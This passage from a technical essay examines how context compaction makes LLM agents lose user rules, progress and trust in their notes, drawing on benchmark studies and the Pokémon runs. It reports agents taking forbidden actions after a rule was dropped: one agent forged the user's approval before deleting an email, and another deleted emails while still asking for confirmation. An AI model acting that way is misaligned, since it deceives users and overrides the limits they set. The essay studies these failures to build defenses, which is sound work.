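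The formula fails because an average can hide large differences between rules. Suppose that half the rules survive each compaction with probability 0.97 and the other half with probability 0.41. The average at the first compaction is still 0.69. By the tenth, almost all the fragile rules are gone, but about 74% (0.97¹⁰) of the durable ones remain. The expected number of missing rules is 3 × (1 − 0.74/2), or about 1.9. These probabilities are chosen to match the data, so they show only that a mixture could produce such a curve.

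The mixture seems to come mainly from differences between the models, since Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. With the models pooled, the three rules disappeared at similar rates. In the 60 runs where the agent had not cheated before its first compaction, the rule against copying was missing from 77% of summaries, the internet rule from 79% and the originality rule from 82%.

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the GPT models, so the later averages come mostly from the models that lose more rules, which should have made the losses look faster. A rule that gets through one summary may be more likely to get through the next. Many of these summaries have a section for instructions, and a model can copy a short list from an old summary more easily than it can find one sentence in a long history, but nobody has tested this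 explanation directly.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, found a steeper decline. They took the safety rules in 20 real agent configurations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact them repeatedly with Claude Code's prompt. After one round 53% of the rules survived, and after five rounds 10%. If each rule had independently had a 53% chance of surviving each round, about 4% (0.53⁵) would have remained after five. Some harnesses send the configuration files containing such rules in full with every request, so the rules may be safer in normal use than this test suggests.

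### Losing a rule and breaking it

An agent that has lost a rule may still never break it. For instance, it may have no reason to use the internet, or it may avoid deleting things without permission by default.

Salle and colleagues found that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction mainly in one model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to their appendix, among runs that broke a rule, the first violation came before any compaction in 10 of 12 for Opus, but in only 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their main text says that lost rules could not have started the cheating because it began before compaction, but this holds mainly for Opus. Most of the GPT violations came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question. That is weak evidence by itself that the omission caused them, since these models' summaries dropped most rules most of the time.

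A better test is to compare how often agents broke rules that a summary had kept with how often they broke rules it had dropped, between one compaction and the next. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 dropped rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 kept ones (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). The rate was higher for dropped rules in both comparisons, but either difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim that dropping a rule caused violations.

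Each test session in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) states a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfill only by breaking the rule. In one example, company policy forbids sending email outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Seven models each attempted nine tasks three times under every condition.

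No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never been given the rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so they often avoided it even without being told to.

A panel of three models judged that the rule had survived in 18 of 81 compacted sessions. The agents never broke it in those sessions, but they broke it 40% of the time in the 63 where it had been lost. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with edited summaries. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. Since only the rule changed, this is strong evidence that its absence caused the violations.

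The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 had seemed immune to the problem, but on the five tasks with company rules, it broke those rules in 53% of sessions when DeepSeek wrote its summaries. DeepSeek's own rate fell from 93% to 13% when GLM wrote the summaries. An agent's good record may therefore depend on its summarizer, and a developer who switches to a cheaper one could cause more violations without changing the agent.

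Compaction affected arbitrary company rules most. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English, but by only 6 points for safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models less likely to disclose such numbers but not less likely to write in other languages, so they can follow an English-only policy only if it is still in their context.

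Chen's 40% is much higher than the 0.6% on ProgramBench mostly because every one of Chen's sessions ends with a request for the forbidden action, while a ProgramBench agent may go through dozens of compactions without having a reason to download anything. The 40% figure is a better guide to what happens when a lost rule becomes relevant, while the 0.6% is more useful for judging how often that led to a violation in one kind of long coding task.

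Agents also break rules that are still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session and kept the full history in context. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its responses at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Requirements held up better than prohibitions in three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data, but Gemma 4 31B followed both almost perfectly. The rules covered only formatting, so we don't yet know whether compliance with bans on real actions declines as quickly.

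Wang and colleagues found something similar when they asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an answer that followed a rule and one that broke it. On one set of agent histories, the model chose correctly 46% of the time when it had never seen the rule, and only 65% of the time when the rule was at the start of a 100,000-token history. It chose correctly 98% of the time when the rule came directly after a summary, near the end of a much shorter context. Avoiding compaction would therefore not have solved the problem for this model.

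### Why the studies' rates differ so much

The share of rules that survived one compaction ranges from about four in five to one in six:

| Test | What the summary had to keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Users' instructions of all kinds | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three rules from the task prompt | 69% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules from agent configurations | 53% |
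| Chen | One company rule or safety norm | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | One rule added to a long history | 17% |

The 17% figure averages eight very different methods. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories, and repeated this for three kinds of work. Two of the methods did not write summaries. One kept only the last five turns and the other deleted individual words, and almost none of the rules survived either method. Three small or medium-sized open-weight models, one of them tested with two different prompts, kept about 9% of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, with results from 6.7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the material. Salle and colleagues used larger models, so their higher rates are not surprising.

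Summary length also matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the open-weight models reduced 100,000-token histories to summaries of 350 to 860 tokens. These were hardly longer than their summaries of 10,000-token histories, which kept up to about 90% of the rules. Chen asked for very short summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents broke 7% of them. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. Real harnesses usually allow far more than 15 words, so the problem is probably less severe in practice than in Chen's main results.

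A rule's position also affects whether it survives. With one of the better open-weight setups, 36% of rules survived when placed in the first user message, 57% in the middle of the history and 80% in the last message before compaction. Later rules are closer to the summary request, which comes at the end of the history.

Finally, an added rule may have little to do with the surrounding work. Wang and colleagues built their chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat a preference from the first conversation as no longer applying. With one of its two prompts, GPT-5.4-mini did worst on these histories, and the open-weight models kept hardly any rules. Joining conversations doesn't fully explain the losses, because the open-weight models also lost at least 80% of the rules in research histories that came from a single session. The researchers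 also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, even though agents sometimes repeated them while working, which gave the summarizer another chance to include them.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to preserve every user constraint that should continue to apply. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction, the share of constraints kept on the stitched chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models still lost most of the constraints.

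Users can slightly improve the odds that a rule stays in the summary. In one setup, introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating the rule also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and there was almost none after about thirty. Compacting earlier would give the summarizer shorter histories to work from, but it would also mean more compactions, each of which could lose something.

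Storing constraints outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and save any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the harness adds after every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the material, and raised the share of answers that followed them from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The small model has little text to process because it reads only the user's messages, and most of an agent's context consists of tool results.

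Chen's version, called constraint pinning, reinserts each rule verbatim after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero across all seven models, and the pinned text took up only about 47 tokens. Violations also stayed at zero when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. Agents completed 99% of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the context, so repeating the rules does not seem to make agents refuse too much.

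Rules in the system message, which holds the harness's standing instructions, did not need pinning. Compaction did not increase violations of these rules because the harness left that message unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. A rule saved in `MEMORY.md` therefore protects the user reliably only if the harness reloads the file after each compaction.

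Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and sort everything in the context by type. Their system keeps safety rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and discards past events first. A program then checks that every rule is still present. If the rules don't fit in the available space, the system reports the result as unsafe instead of dropping some of them. In their tests, 96% of safety rules were preserved over five rounds.

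Keeping a rule's own text in the context protects the rule, whatever happens to the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this research, instead concludes that rewriting the context causes constraint loss and shortening it does not. But keeping only the last five turns shortens a history without rewriting it, and in Wang and colleagues' main test this lost nearly every rule. The review relies partly on the finding by Lindenbauer and colleagues that agents solved as many software-repair tasks with placeholders for old tool results as with summaries. That experiment measured solved tasks and did not test whether rules were kept, and the original request always stayed in the context.

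All of these methods depend on recognizing a rule. Losing "the patient is allergic to penicillin" is just as dangerous as losing "never prescribe penicillin", but it is harder to recognize as a rule because it is phrased as a fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore have a model estimate whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe, instead of looking for words such as "never". The list that Wang and colleagues used included 88% of the limits on actions, the type of rule in Yue's order, and a larger share of every other type.

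Rules can also expire. Yue's order applied only until she gave approval, and a harness that kept repeating it afterwards could make the agent refuse a deletion she had authorized. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates. A harness for everyday use would also need to remove constraints that the user has withdrawn.

Restating a rule does not guarantee that the agent follows it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the order just after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. One agent wrote a statement that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same response, and eventually deleted eight emails. The tool did not require the user to confirm each deletion. If it had, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval,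 even with the order missing from its summary.

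## Lost progress and repeated work

An agent that has lost a rule can often keep working without disruption, but losing track of the work itself is more disruptive. The agent may lose progress, meaning that work or something it learned from that work is gone, or it may repeat work it has already done. One problem often leads to the other, but either can happen alone.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. The researchers saved the state of the apps at a compaction, then continued the task from that point several times, sometimes with the full history and sometimes with the summary.

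In one task, the user asked how much money they had received from coworkers through a payment app since a certain date. Before compaction, the agent had found 36 payments totaling 1,676 but had not checked which came from coworkers. The summary omitted the restriction to coworkers and gave 1,676 as the answer. With the full history, the agent found the correct figure, 786, in all three continuations. With the summary, it submitted 1,676 immediately in two of three.

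In the other task, the agent had to split an internet bill among roommates. It had already read the documentation for logging in to two of the apps and searching the contacts. The summary recorded this but left out the exact commands. Every continuation succeeded, but those that started from the summary took 14 steps on average instead of nine, mainly because the agent reopened the same pages.

Across 197 compactions on AppWorld, a compaction's effect on success was almost unrelated to its effect on the number of remaining steps (correlation 0.004). The correlation was hardly stronger on two other benchmarks. Most compactions did not change the success rate at all, so there was little variation to correlate. Still, a developer who watches only for repeated steps would miss failures like the one with the coworkers.

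### Five incidents from the Pokémon runs

In most of the well-known incidents where Claude got stuck in *Pokémon Red*, poor memory was only part of the cause, although viewers often blamed it.

The clearest case of lost progress happened in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the Pokémon game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to get out of the cave on its second attempt at the game. For the third attempt, the developer added separate files for short-term and long-term notes, which improved navigation. After about 25 hours in the cave, Claude lost a battle, and the game moved it back to a Pokémon Center it had visited before entering. Claude wrongly concluded that it had already gotten through Mt. Moon, so it deleted all its notes on the routes inside.

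The note files had worked as intended, but Claude saw that it was outside the cave and wrongly concluded that it had crossed it. If Claude had checked which side of the cave it was on, it would have caught the mistake before deleting anything.

Opus 4.6 lost its description of the floor switches in Victory Road because, according to one viewer, it deleted the note while tidying up its files. This was a memory failure, caused by the model's poor judgment of what was worth keeping. Weak reasoning made the loss worse, because Opus 4.6 rarely thought to find the right tile before it started pushing boulders.

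When earlier Claude models used Dig to leave a cave, they lost their progress in the game itself. This was a failure of reasoning, because they gave up hours of work to escape a temporary difficulty. A model without good notes then also had to work out each puzzle again. Opus 4.7 had written down its solutions, so one viewer thought that using Dig would only have wasted its time.

Opus 4.5 repeated work without losing progress when it tried to reach the gym of a leader named Erika. A small tree blocked the way, and Opus 4.5 had to remove it with a move called Cut. For about four days, or 8,000 steps, it walked around the building looking for a gap. It knew that Cut had something to do with the solution and tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and did other things. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

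Poor vision alone doesn't explain the delay, since the same model could recognize the tree when it returned. Opus 4.5 was looking for an open path and ignored other things on the screen. It did the same in a hideout it visited before returning to the tree, where it spent about 9,000 steps near one spot. The way forward was to the left, but its goal was to the right. Although it stood there dozens of times, it seemed to notice the tiles on its left fewer than five times. A record of failed laps might have made it change its approach sooner, but the original fault was in attention and reasoning.

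Opus 4.5 showed all three faults in Silph Co., the office tower where it kept overlooking the key card. It spent 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 in the whole game up to that point. It misidentified the card, undervalued it, and had trouble keeping track of which of the many floors it had searched. From a complete list, the model could at least have seen that it had found nothing on any floor, which is a good reason to suspect the search method.

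Opus 4.7 was quicker to try something else, which helped within a puzzle but often made it leave an area it could have finished. For instance, it left a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up caves, although the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. It then had to travel back, repeating the journey.

### What summaries leave out

In coding and office work, agents often repeat a failed attempt because the summary lists what they did but omits what didn't work and why. The prompts that request these summaries encourage this omission. OpenClaw's prompt has headings for work that is done, in progress or blocked, and for key decisions and next steps. The heading for blocked work covers only problems that still prevent progress, so a failed attempt has no obvious place once the agent has found another approach. The instructions also allow the model to remove anything "no longer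 relevant" when it later updates the summary. In the earlier example of the slow product page, the summary left out the abandoned attempt at serving stored copies, so the agent could easily try it again.

Woolford and Suzuki collected complaints from users of coding agents, including that after compaction, agents revive rejected approaches and redo finished work. They also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which agents continued software repairs from either the full history or a summary. Some summaries kept the right file and the relevant pieces of code, but agents working from them still failed to finish repairs that agents with the full history completed.

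Woolford and Suzuki's own case, the fix for text copied from a terminal, shows how an agent can lose an answer it has already found and then work on the same question again. Before compaction, the agent had considered whether an extension could change how Pi copies text and had found a way to do it. The researchers continued the session 35 times with each of three compaction methods, to compare with the 15 runs without compaction.

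| What the agent received | Runs that kept to the original plan |
|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| All of the agent's visible messages, with tool calls shortened | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| A digest with only the latest messages in detail | 12 of 35 |

Even with the full history, agents in six of the 15 runs wondered again whether the plan was possible or too fragile, but each time they decided in its favor, usually within a step or two. After compaction, agents could easily raise the same doubts by reading the code, but the answer was much harder to find again. In 14 of the 22 runs where agents with Pi's default summary abandoned the plan, they did so because they had concluded that it was impossible.

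Pi's summaries may have encouraged this conclusion. In 26 of 35 cases, the summary included a flat claim that an extension could not do what the agent had found a way to do. For this model, though, the wording of the summary had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overcame a very negative summary. GPT-6.1 Terra, a stronger model, abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with Pi's summary, but kept to it in 14 of 20 when it could read the earlier messages word for word.

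Agents also recovered by repeating work. Nearly all the compacted runs that kept to the plan first reread the file containing the copying code, which none of the agents with the full history needed to do. Agents that already had the plan in mind when they reread the file kept to it in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that having the plan in mind made the difference, because more careful agents might have been more likely both to have it in mind and to keep to it.

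Woolford and Suzuki designed the most successful of the three methods themselves, and they chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it. The results show how a decision can get lost, but not how often that happens.

One remedy is to treat a failed attempt as information that the agent still needs. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes a system that deletes a failed branch only when it no longer limits what the agent can sensibly do next, and keeps errors that still affect later decisions. It is hard to tell when a branch can be safely deleted, because a failed fix may seem irrelevant until its replacement also fails.

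### Testing a single compaction

An agent may fail or repeat itself for reasons unrelated to compaction. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, an earlier study by the same group, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of compaction on AppWorld. They used MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summarizer. At each of 590 compactions, they restored the state of the apps and let the agent take up to five further actions, with either the text it had before the compaction or the new summary. They ran 4,640 of these short continuations.

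At the first action, the summary caused about 11 more errors per 100 continuations but only about three more repeated calls. The increase in repeated calls was larger at the second action. This order suggests that the agent first tried to continue, ran into an error because it lacked something it had known before, and then went back to get it. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from missing information, a distorted account of progress, or the agent's failure to use what the summary contained.

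Some agents also didn't realize that they had finished. The researchers went back to the last decision in each task and sampled the agent's next action ten times. With a context budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had a truncated history that left the most recent steps unchanged. The summary's list of completed and remaining items evidently made it harder for the agent to tell that nothing was left to do.

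From these observations the researchers developed TRACE, a method for testing summaries and improving the prompt that produces them. Let G be the number of actions, among the first K after a compaction, that either cause an error or exactly repeat an earlier call. The cost of a summary s is

ΔG(s) = E[G with the summary] − E[G with the earlier text]

where E is the average over several continuations. If an agent makes 0.5 such actions on average with the earlier text and 1.3 with the summary, the summary costs 0.8. Subtracting the first figure matters because agents make some mistakes anyway.

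The model wrote three summaries at each of 12 selected compactions, and TRACE identified the best and the worst. A copy of MiniMax-M3 then compared these pairs, without seeing what the agents had done, and proposed five new versions of the summary prompt. The researchers kept the version with which agents most often solved a task twice in a row. This happens before anyone uses the agent for real work, whereas Slipstream checks each summary during the task.

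The table shows the results on 168 test tasks, each attempted twice.

| | Average success | Solved both times | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| OpenClaw's original prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| Prompt revised with TRACE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |

Compaction reduced the share of tasks that the agent solved both times more than the share it solved at least once. Its main effect was that the agent solved only sometimes what it had solved reliably before. TRACE recovered less than half of the loss. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, the revised prompt raised average success from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% without compaction.

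These gains may overstate how much better the summaries became at preserving earlier events. The revised prompt contains a lot of advice about AppWorld, such as which app holds the user's contacts and which command ends a task, so a summary written with it can include facts the agent never learned during the task. But the prompt also includes an instruction to record any command that failed and the version that worked, "so future calls do not repeat the mistake." OpenClaw's headings tend to leave out this kind of information.

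Another limitation of TRACE is that it would rate the summary in the coworker example highly, because an agent that immediately submits the wrong total causes no errors and repeats nothing. In the later study, the researchers therefore let each continuation run to the end of the task and measured both success and the number of steps. They ran nine continuations with the summary and nine without it for each of the 197 compactions.

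Of these compactions, 151 made the rest of the task longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than half. Even in runs that failed, 43 of 67 compactions made no difference to the chance of success. A failed run may thus contain one damaging summary among several harmless ones, and an agent may succeed despite a damaging summary.

Bad summaries were also partly due to chance. When the researchers examined 13 compactions that had shaped their revised prompt, they found only four in which the original prompt produced the same fault again and the revised prompt removed it. In the coworker task, new summaries from the original prompt led to the wrong answer all three times, while those from the revised prompt led to the right one every time. Both studies used context budgets of only a few thousand tokens, so they are better evidence of what a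 compaction can do than of how often it does so in a normal harness.

### Repeated work that success rates hide

Most benchmarks report whether an agent finished its task. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) also reports how often the agent had to look things up. The agents had 24 turns to work on planning tasks and could make several tool calls in each. In one condition, the harness dropped older text until the context was a fifth of its normal length.

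GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with its full context and 85% with the shortened one, a difference that could easily be chance. But its calls to retrieve information rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per task, while the number of calls that carried out the work stayed about the same. In all six combinations of model and task type, retrieval rose and completion did not change measurably. DeepSeek's completion rate fell significantly only when the harness cut the context to a tenth.

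When Liu put the missing information back, about half of the extra retrieval disappeared, which is good evidence that losing the information had caused much of the repetition. A shortened context of the same size that preserved the important facts also avoided most of the extra retrieval. Repetition did not increase in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where the agent can see what it needs by looking around again. Repeated work therefore depends on the task as well as on the compaction method. Repeating a quick lookup is also easier to tolerate than rerunning an experiment that took an hour.

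### When a long history causes repetition

Keeping the full history can also lead to repetition. Google reported in 2025 that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens while it played *Pokémon*, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This is probably because a language model continues the text in its context. If that text contains hundreds of attempts to walk through the same wall, another attempt fits the pattern, even though the text also shows that none of them worked.

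An agent that has forgotten its failures can therefore behave much like one whose context is full of them. The first needs a reminder of what failed, but the second may do better if a short statement, such as "this wall is solid," replaces the record of hundreds of attempts. Opus 4.5's quick success when it returned to the gym would fit this explanation, since its earlier laps were probably no longer in its context. It may also have approached the building from a better direction.

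Evidence on newer models is indirect but mostly encouraging. In all 15 of Woolford and Suzuki's runs without compaction, Qwen3.8-27B went ahead with a plan it had not yet begun to build, even though the history took up most of a 176,000-token window. In Franke's experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash let its context grow to more than 900,000 tokens and made fewer requests than the version that archived old material. Viewers also found that Opus 4.5 detected repetition in its context sooner than earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.7 sooner still.

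None of this shows that the tendency is gone. A coding session is much more varied than thousands of button presses in a cave, and *LEAPS* found that recent models still lose track of changing situations in very long texts. A better test would start a new model from the same saved game many times, with histories of different lengths, and count how often it repeated a move that had already failed.

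### The absent-minded driver

Long before language-model agents existed, economists studied decisions by people who forget what they have done, a condition called imperfect recall. The best-known example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

A man is driving home at night on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has passed the other, so he has to follow the same rule at both.

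If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

V(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, which gives p = 2/3 and a payoff of 4/3. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would get 4 every time.

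Piccione and Rubinstein studied a puzzle this creates. Suppose the driver plans to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. That is more than the 1 he expects from his plan, so he seems to have a reason to change it, even though he always knew he would reach an exit.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the best plan does not have this problem if the driver reasons correctly. If he continues with probability p = 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the exit in front of him is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth 2/5 · 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

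An agent in a cave can get stuck in a similar way at a junction where the left passage leads back to the same place and the right one leads out. If the agent's context contains the same text each time it arrives, the model computes the same probabilities each time. An agent that always takes the most probable action, and goes left on its first visit, will go left on every later visit and never get out.

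Most agents choose with some randomness, so they eventually leave. If the model goes right with probability q, it needs 1/q visits on average, or 100 visits when q is 1%. Randomness helps this agent, as it helps the driver, because neither can do one thing on the first visit and another on the second.

If the agent writes "went left, came back here" in a notebook, its context is different on the second visit, and it can go right. When only one of ten passages leads out, an agent that picks at random without remembering its failures needs ten tries on average, while one that crosses off each failure needs an average of 5.5 and never more than ten.

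Real agents usually remember a little more than the driver because they can see their latest steps. They may therefore notice a short loop, but a loop longer than the text they keep is harder to detect. In Hu's *Pokémon* harness, where a summary replaced the history every 20 steps, an agent walking in a 30-step circle could notice only if the summary or its notes mentioned the earlier lap. It would also have to recognize the place when it returned, which was often difficult for the Claude models.

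Wrongly marking a passage as ruled out is worse than not marking it at all. If an agent crosses off the passage that leads out and trusts its note, it will never get out, whereas an agent that chooses at random eventually will. Opus 4.5 found the key card in Silph Co. only because it kept going back to floors it had already searched.

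## When an agent should trust its own notes

A note that wrongly rules out the right approach does harm only as long as the agent believes it. The agent may find it hard to decide whether to believe the note, because compaction has usually removed the evidence behind it, such as a screen or a test result. Even a note written in good faith may be mistaken or out of date.

An agent can believe a false note, ignore a true one, or recheck something it has already settled. Reducing one of these errors often increases another. An agent that doubts all its notes will rarely act on a false one, but it gains little from having notes.

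### False notes that agents believed

The best-known case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's search for tea in *Pokémon Blue*. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants a special item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

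The mistake came from training, but it lasted because the agent had made it a goal. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where a false statement enters the agent's goals or summary and the agent then treats it as fact. This can take a very long time to undo, because the same error may be in several parts of the context. If the agent corrects its goal but not its summary, the next summary can bring the error back. Gemini also developed strange plans in this state. In one, it would walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. In another, it would let its whole team faint so that the game would return it to a Pokémon Center, losing half its money.

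Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own false notes during the 112,000 steps it spent in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not work out how pressing the switches affected the barriers, and it kept recording its wrong conclusions. A viewer thought it eventually found the key it needed more or less by chance. Nobody has separated the harm done by the bad notes from the harm done by the bad reasoning that produced them. But when an agent records a wrong conclusion, it starts its next visit from that conclusion instead of getting a fresh chance to reason correctly.

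A true note can also become false when the agent rewrites it. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu describes a *FireRed* run in which the model Kimi K3 delivered Oak's Parcel and recorded the delivery. Sixteen minutes later, the agent rewrote its notes, left that line out, and copied the errand back in as unfinished. Compaction then removed the delivery from the history, so the agent walked back to do the errand again and lost about 470 steps.

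In these cases, nothing in the context clearly contradicted the note. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested cases where something did. They gave four small Qwen3 models simple tasks, such as booking a meeting room, and each prompt contained both an outdated note and the correct answer from an authoritative source. They then made the note more convincing, for example by giving it a more recent date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

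| Model size (parameters) | Plain outdated note | Most convincing version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models resisted the plain note but were the easiest to mislead with a false date. They could read the dates correctly, and a note dated just one day later than the correct entry changed their answers. This effect disappeared when a heading identified the text as notes. Frontier models are far larger and may behave differently, but a harness can easily add such a heading.

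### True notes that agents ignored

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the opposite problem in *Pokémon Red*. It wrote notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them, and viewers used to guess whether it would consult them and which part it would use. Opus 4.5 was much better at using its notes, and could usually follow directions it had written down earlier. Because it relied on its notes more, a wrong note could do more damage.

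The developer of the Claude run also told the model to rely on its notes over what it remembered about the game from training, because that knowledge was often more harmful than helpful. For example, Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it sometimes looked for a way along Route 4 that avoided the Mt. Moon cave, though none exists. The prompt for the second Gemini run included a similar instruction to play as a newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. The model avoided several of its earlier mistakes, but Google thinks the instruction may also have hurt it in a few critical places where its knowledge would have helped.

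An instruction to prefer the notes works only if the notes come from what the agent has seen. If the agent writes a false memory from training into its notes, as Gemini did with the Tea, the instruction makes it trust that memory more.

Agents can also fail to use a note that is already in the context. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents facts such as an agreed refund, changed them in a later session, and then set tasks that required the latest value. When GPT-4.1-mini used a memory that searched for relevant past text, the right value reached its context in 55 cases, but the model acted on it in only 30. In some of these failures, the model couldn't tell which value was current, because the search often returned the old and new values together without showing which was newer. The agent completed 75–100% of these tasks with a memory that overwrote old values,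 compared with 35–70% using the search.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found clearer evidence that agents can neglect their notes. They altered agents' records of earlier tasks to see whether performance changed. Damaging the step-by-step records usually hurt performance, but damaging the short lessons agents had drawn from them made little difference. In one system that stored only such lessons, removing them lowered the success rate, while replacing their content with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. The agents seemed to benefit more from having an advice section in the prompt than from its content.

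The lessons were often vague, and sometimes the model could already do the task without them. In contrast, the notes that misled agents in Hu and Ramachandran's tests each contained one specific fact that determined the answer. An agent may therefore act on a wrong room number in its notes while ignoring good advice in the same notes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every note would take too long, so an agent needs a way to choose. Let p be the probability that a note is wrong, L the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking it. A check is worthwhile when

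p · L > c

In the Kimi K3 run, the agent lost about 470 steps by acting on the false note. Suppose it could have checked whether it still had the parcel by looking in the player's bag, which takes three steps. Even if only 5% of such notes are wrong, trusting one wastes 0.05 × 470 = 23.5 steps on average, so the agent should look. Checking saves steps on average whenever the error rate is above 3/470, or about 0.6%.

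Now suppose a note gives the position of a shop counter and a mistake would waste ten steps. At the same 5% error rate, the expected loss is half a step, so the agent should walk to the counter without checking the note first. For an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting a user's emails, L is so large that almost any reasonable check is worthwhile.

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds the error only with probability d, the condition becomes

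p · d · L > c

When Opus 4.5 kept searching Silph Co. for the key card, each new search had little chance of finding it because the agent searched every floor in the same faulty way. Trying a different method would have been a better check than repeating the same search.

The rule also tells the agent when to stop. Suppose that looking in the bag reveals 90% of errors. The first look saves about 0.05 × 0.9 × 470 ≈ 21 steps on average and costs three. If it finds nothing wrong, the probability that the note is false falls to

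(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

A second check would then save only about 2.2 steps, which is fewer than it takes, even if its errors are independent of the first check's. The agent should not check again until something happens that could change the answer.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that language models doing long reasoning repeatedly rechecked results they had already derived, and that most of these rechecks found no error and did not change the outcome. The study covered reasoning within a single problem, but an agent with the same habit could recheck its notes after every compaction, especially if the summary didn't mention that it had already checked them.

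### Why ten copies are no better than one

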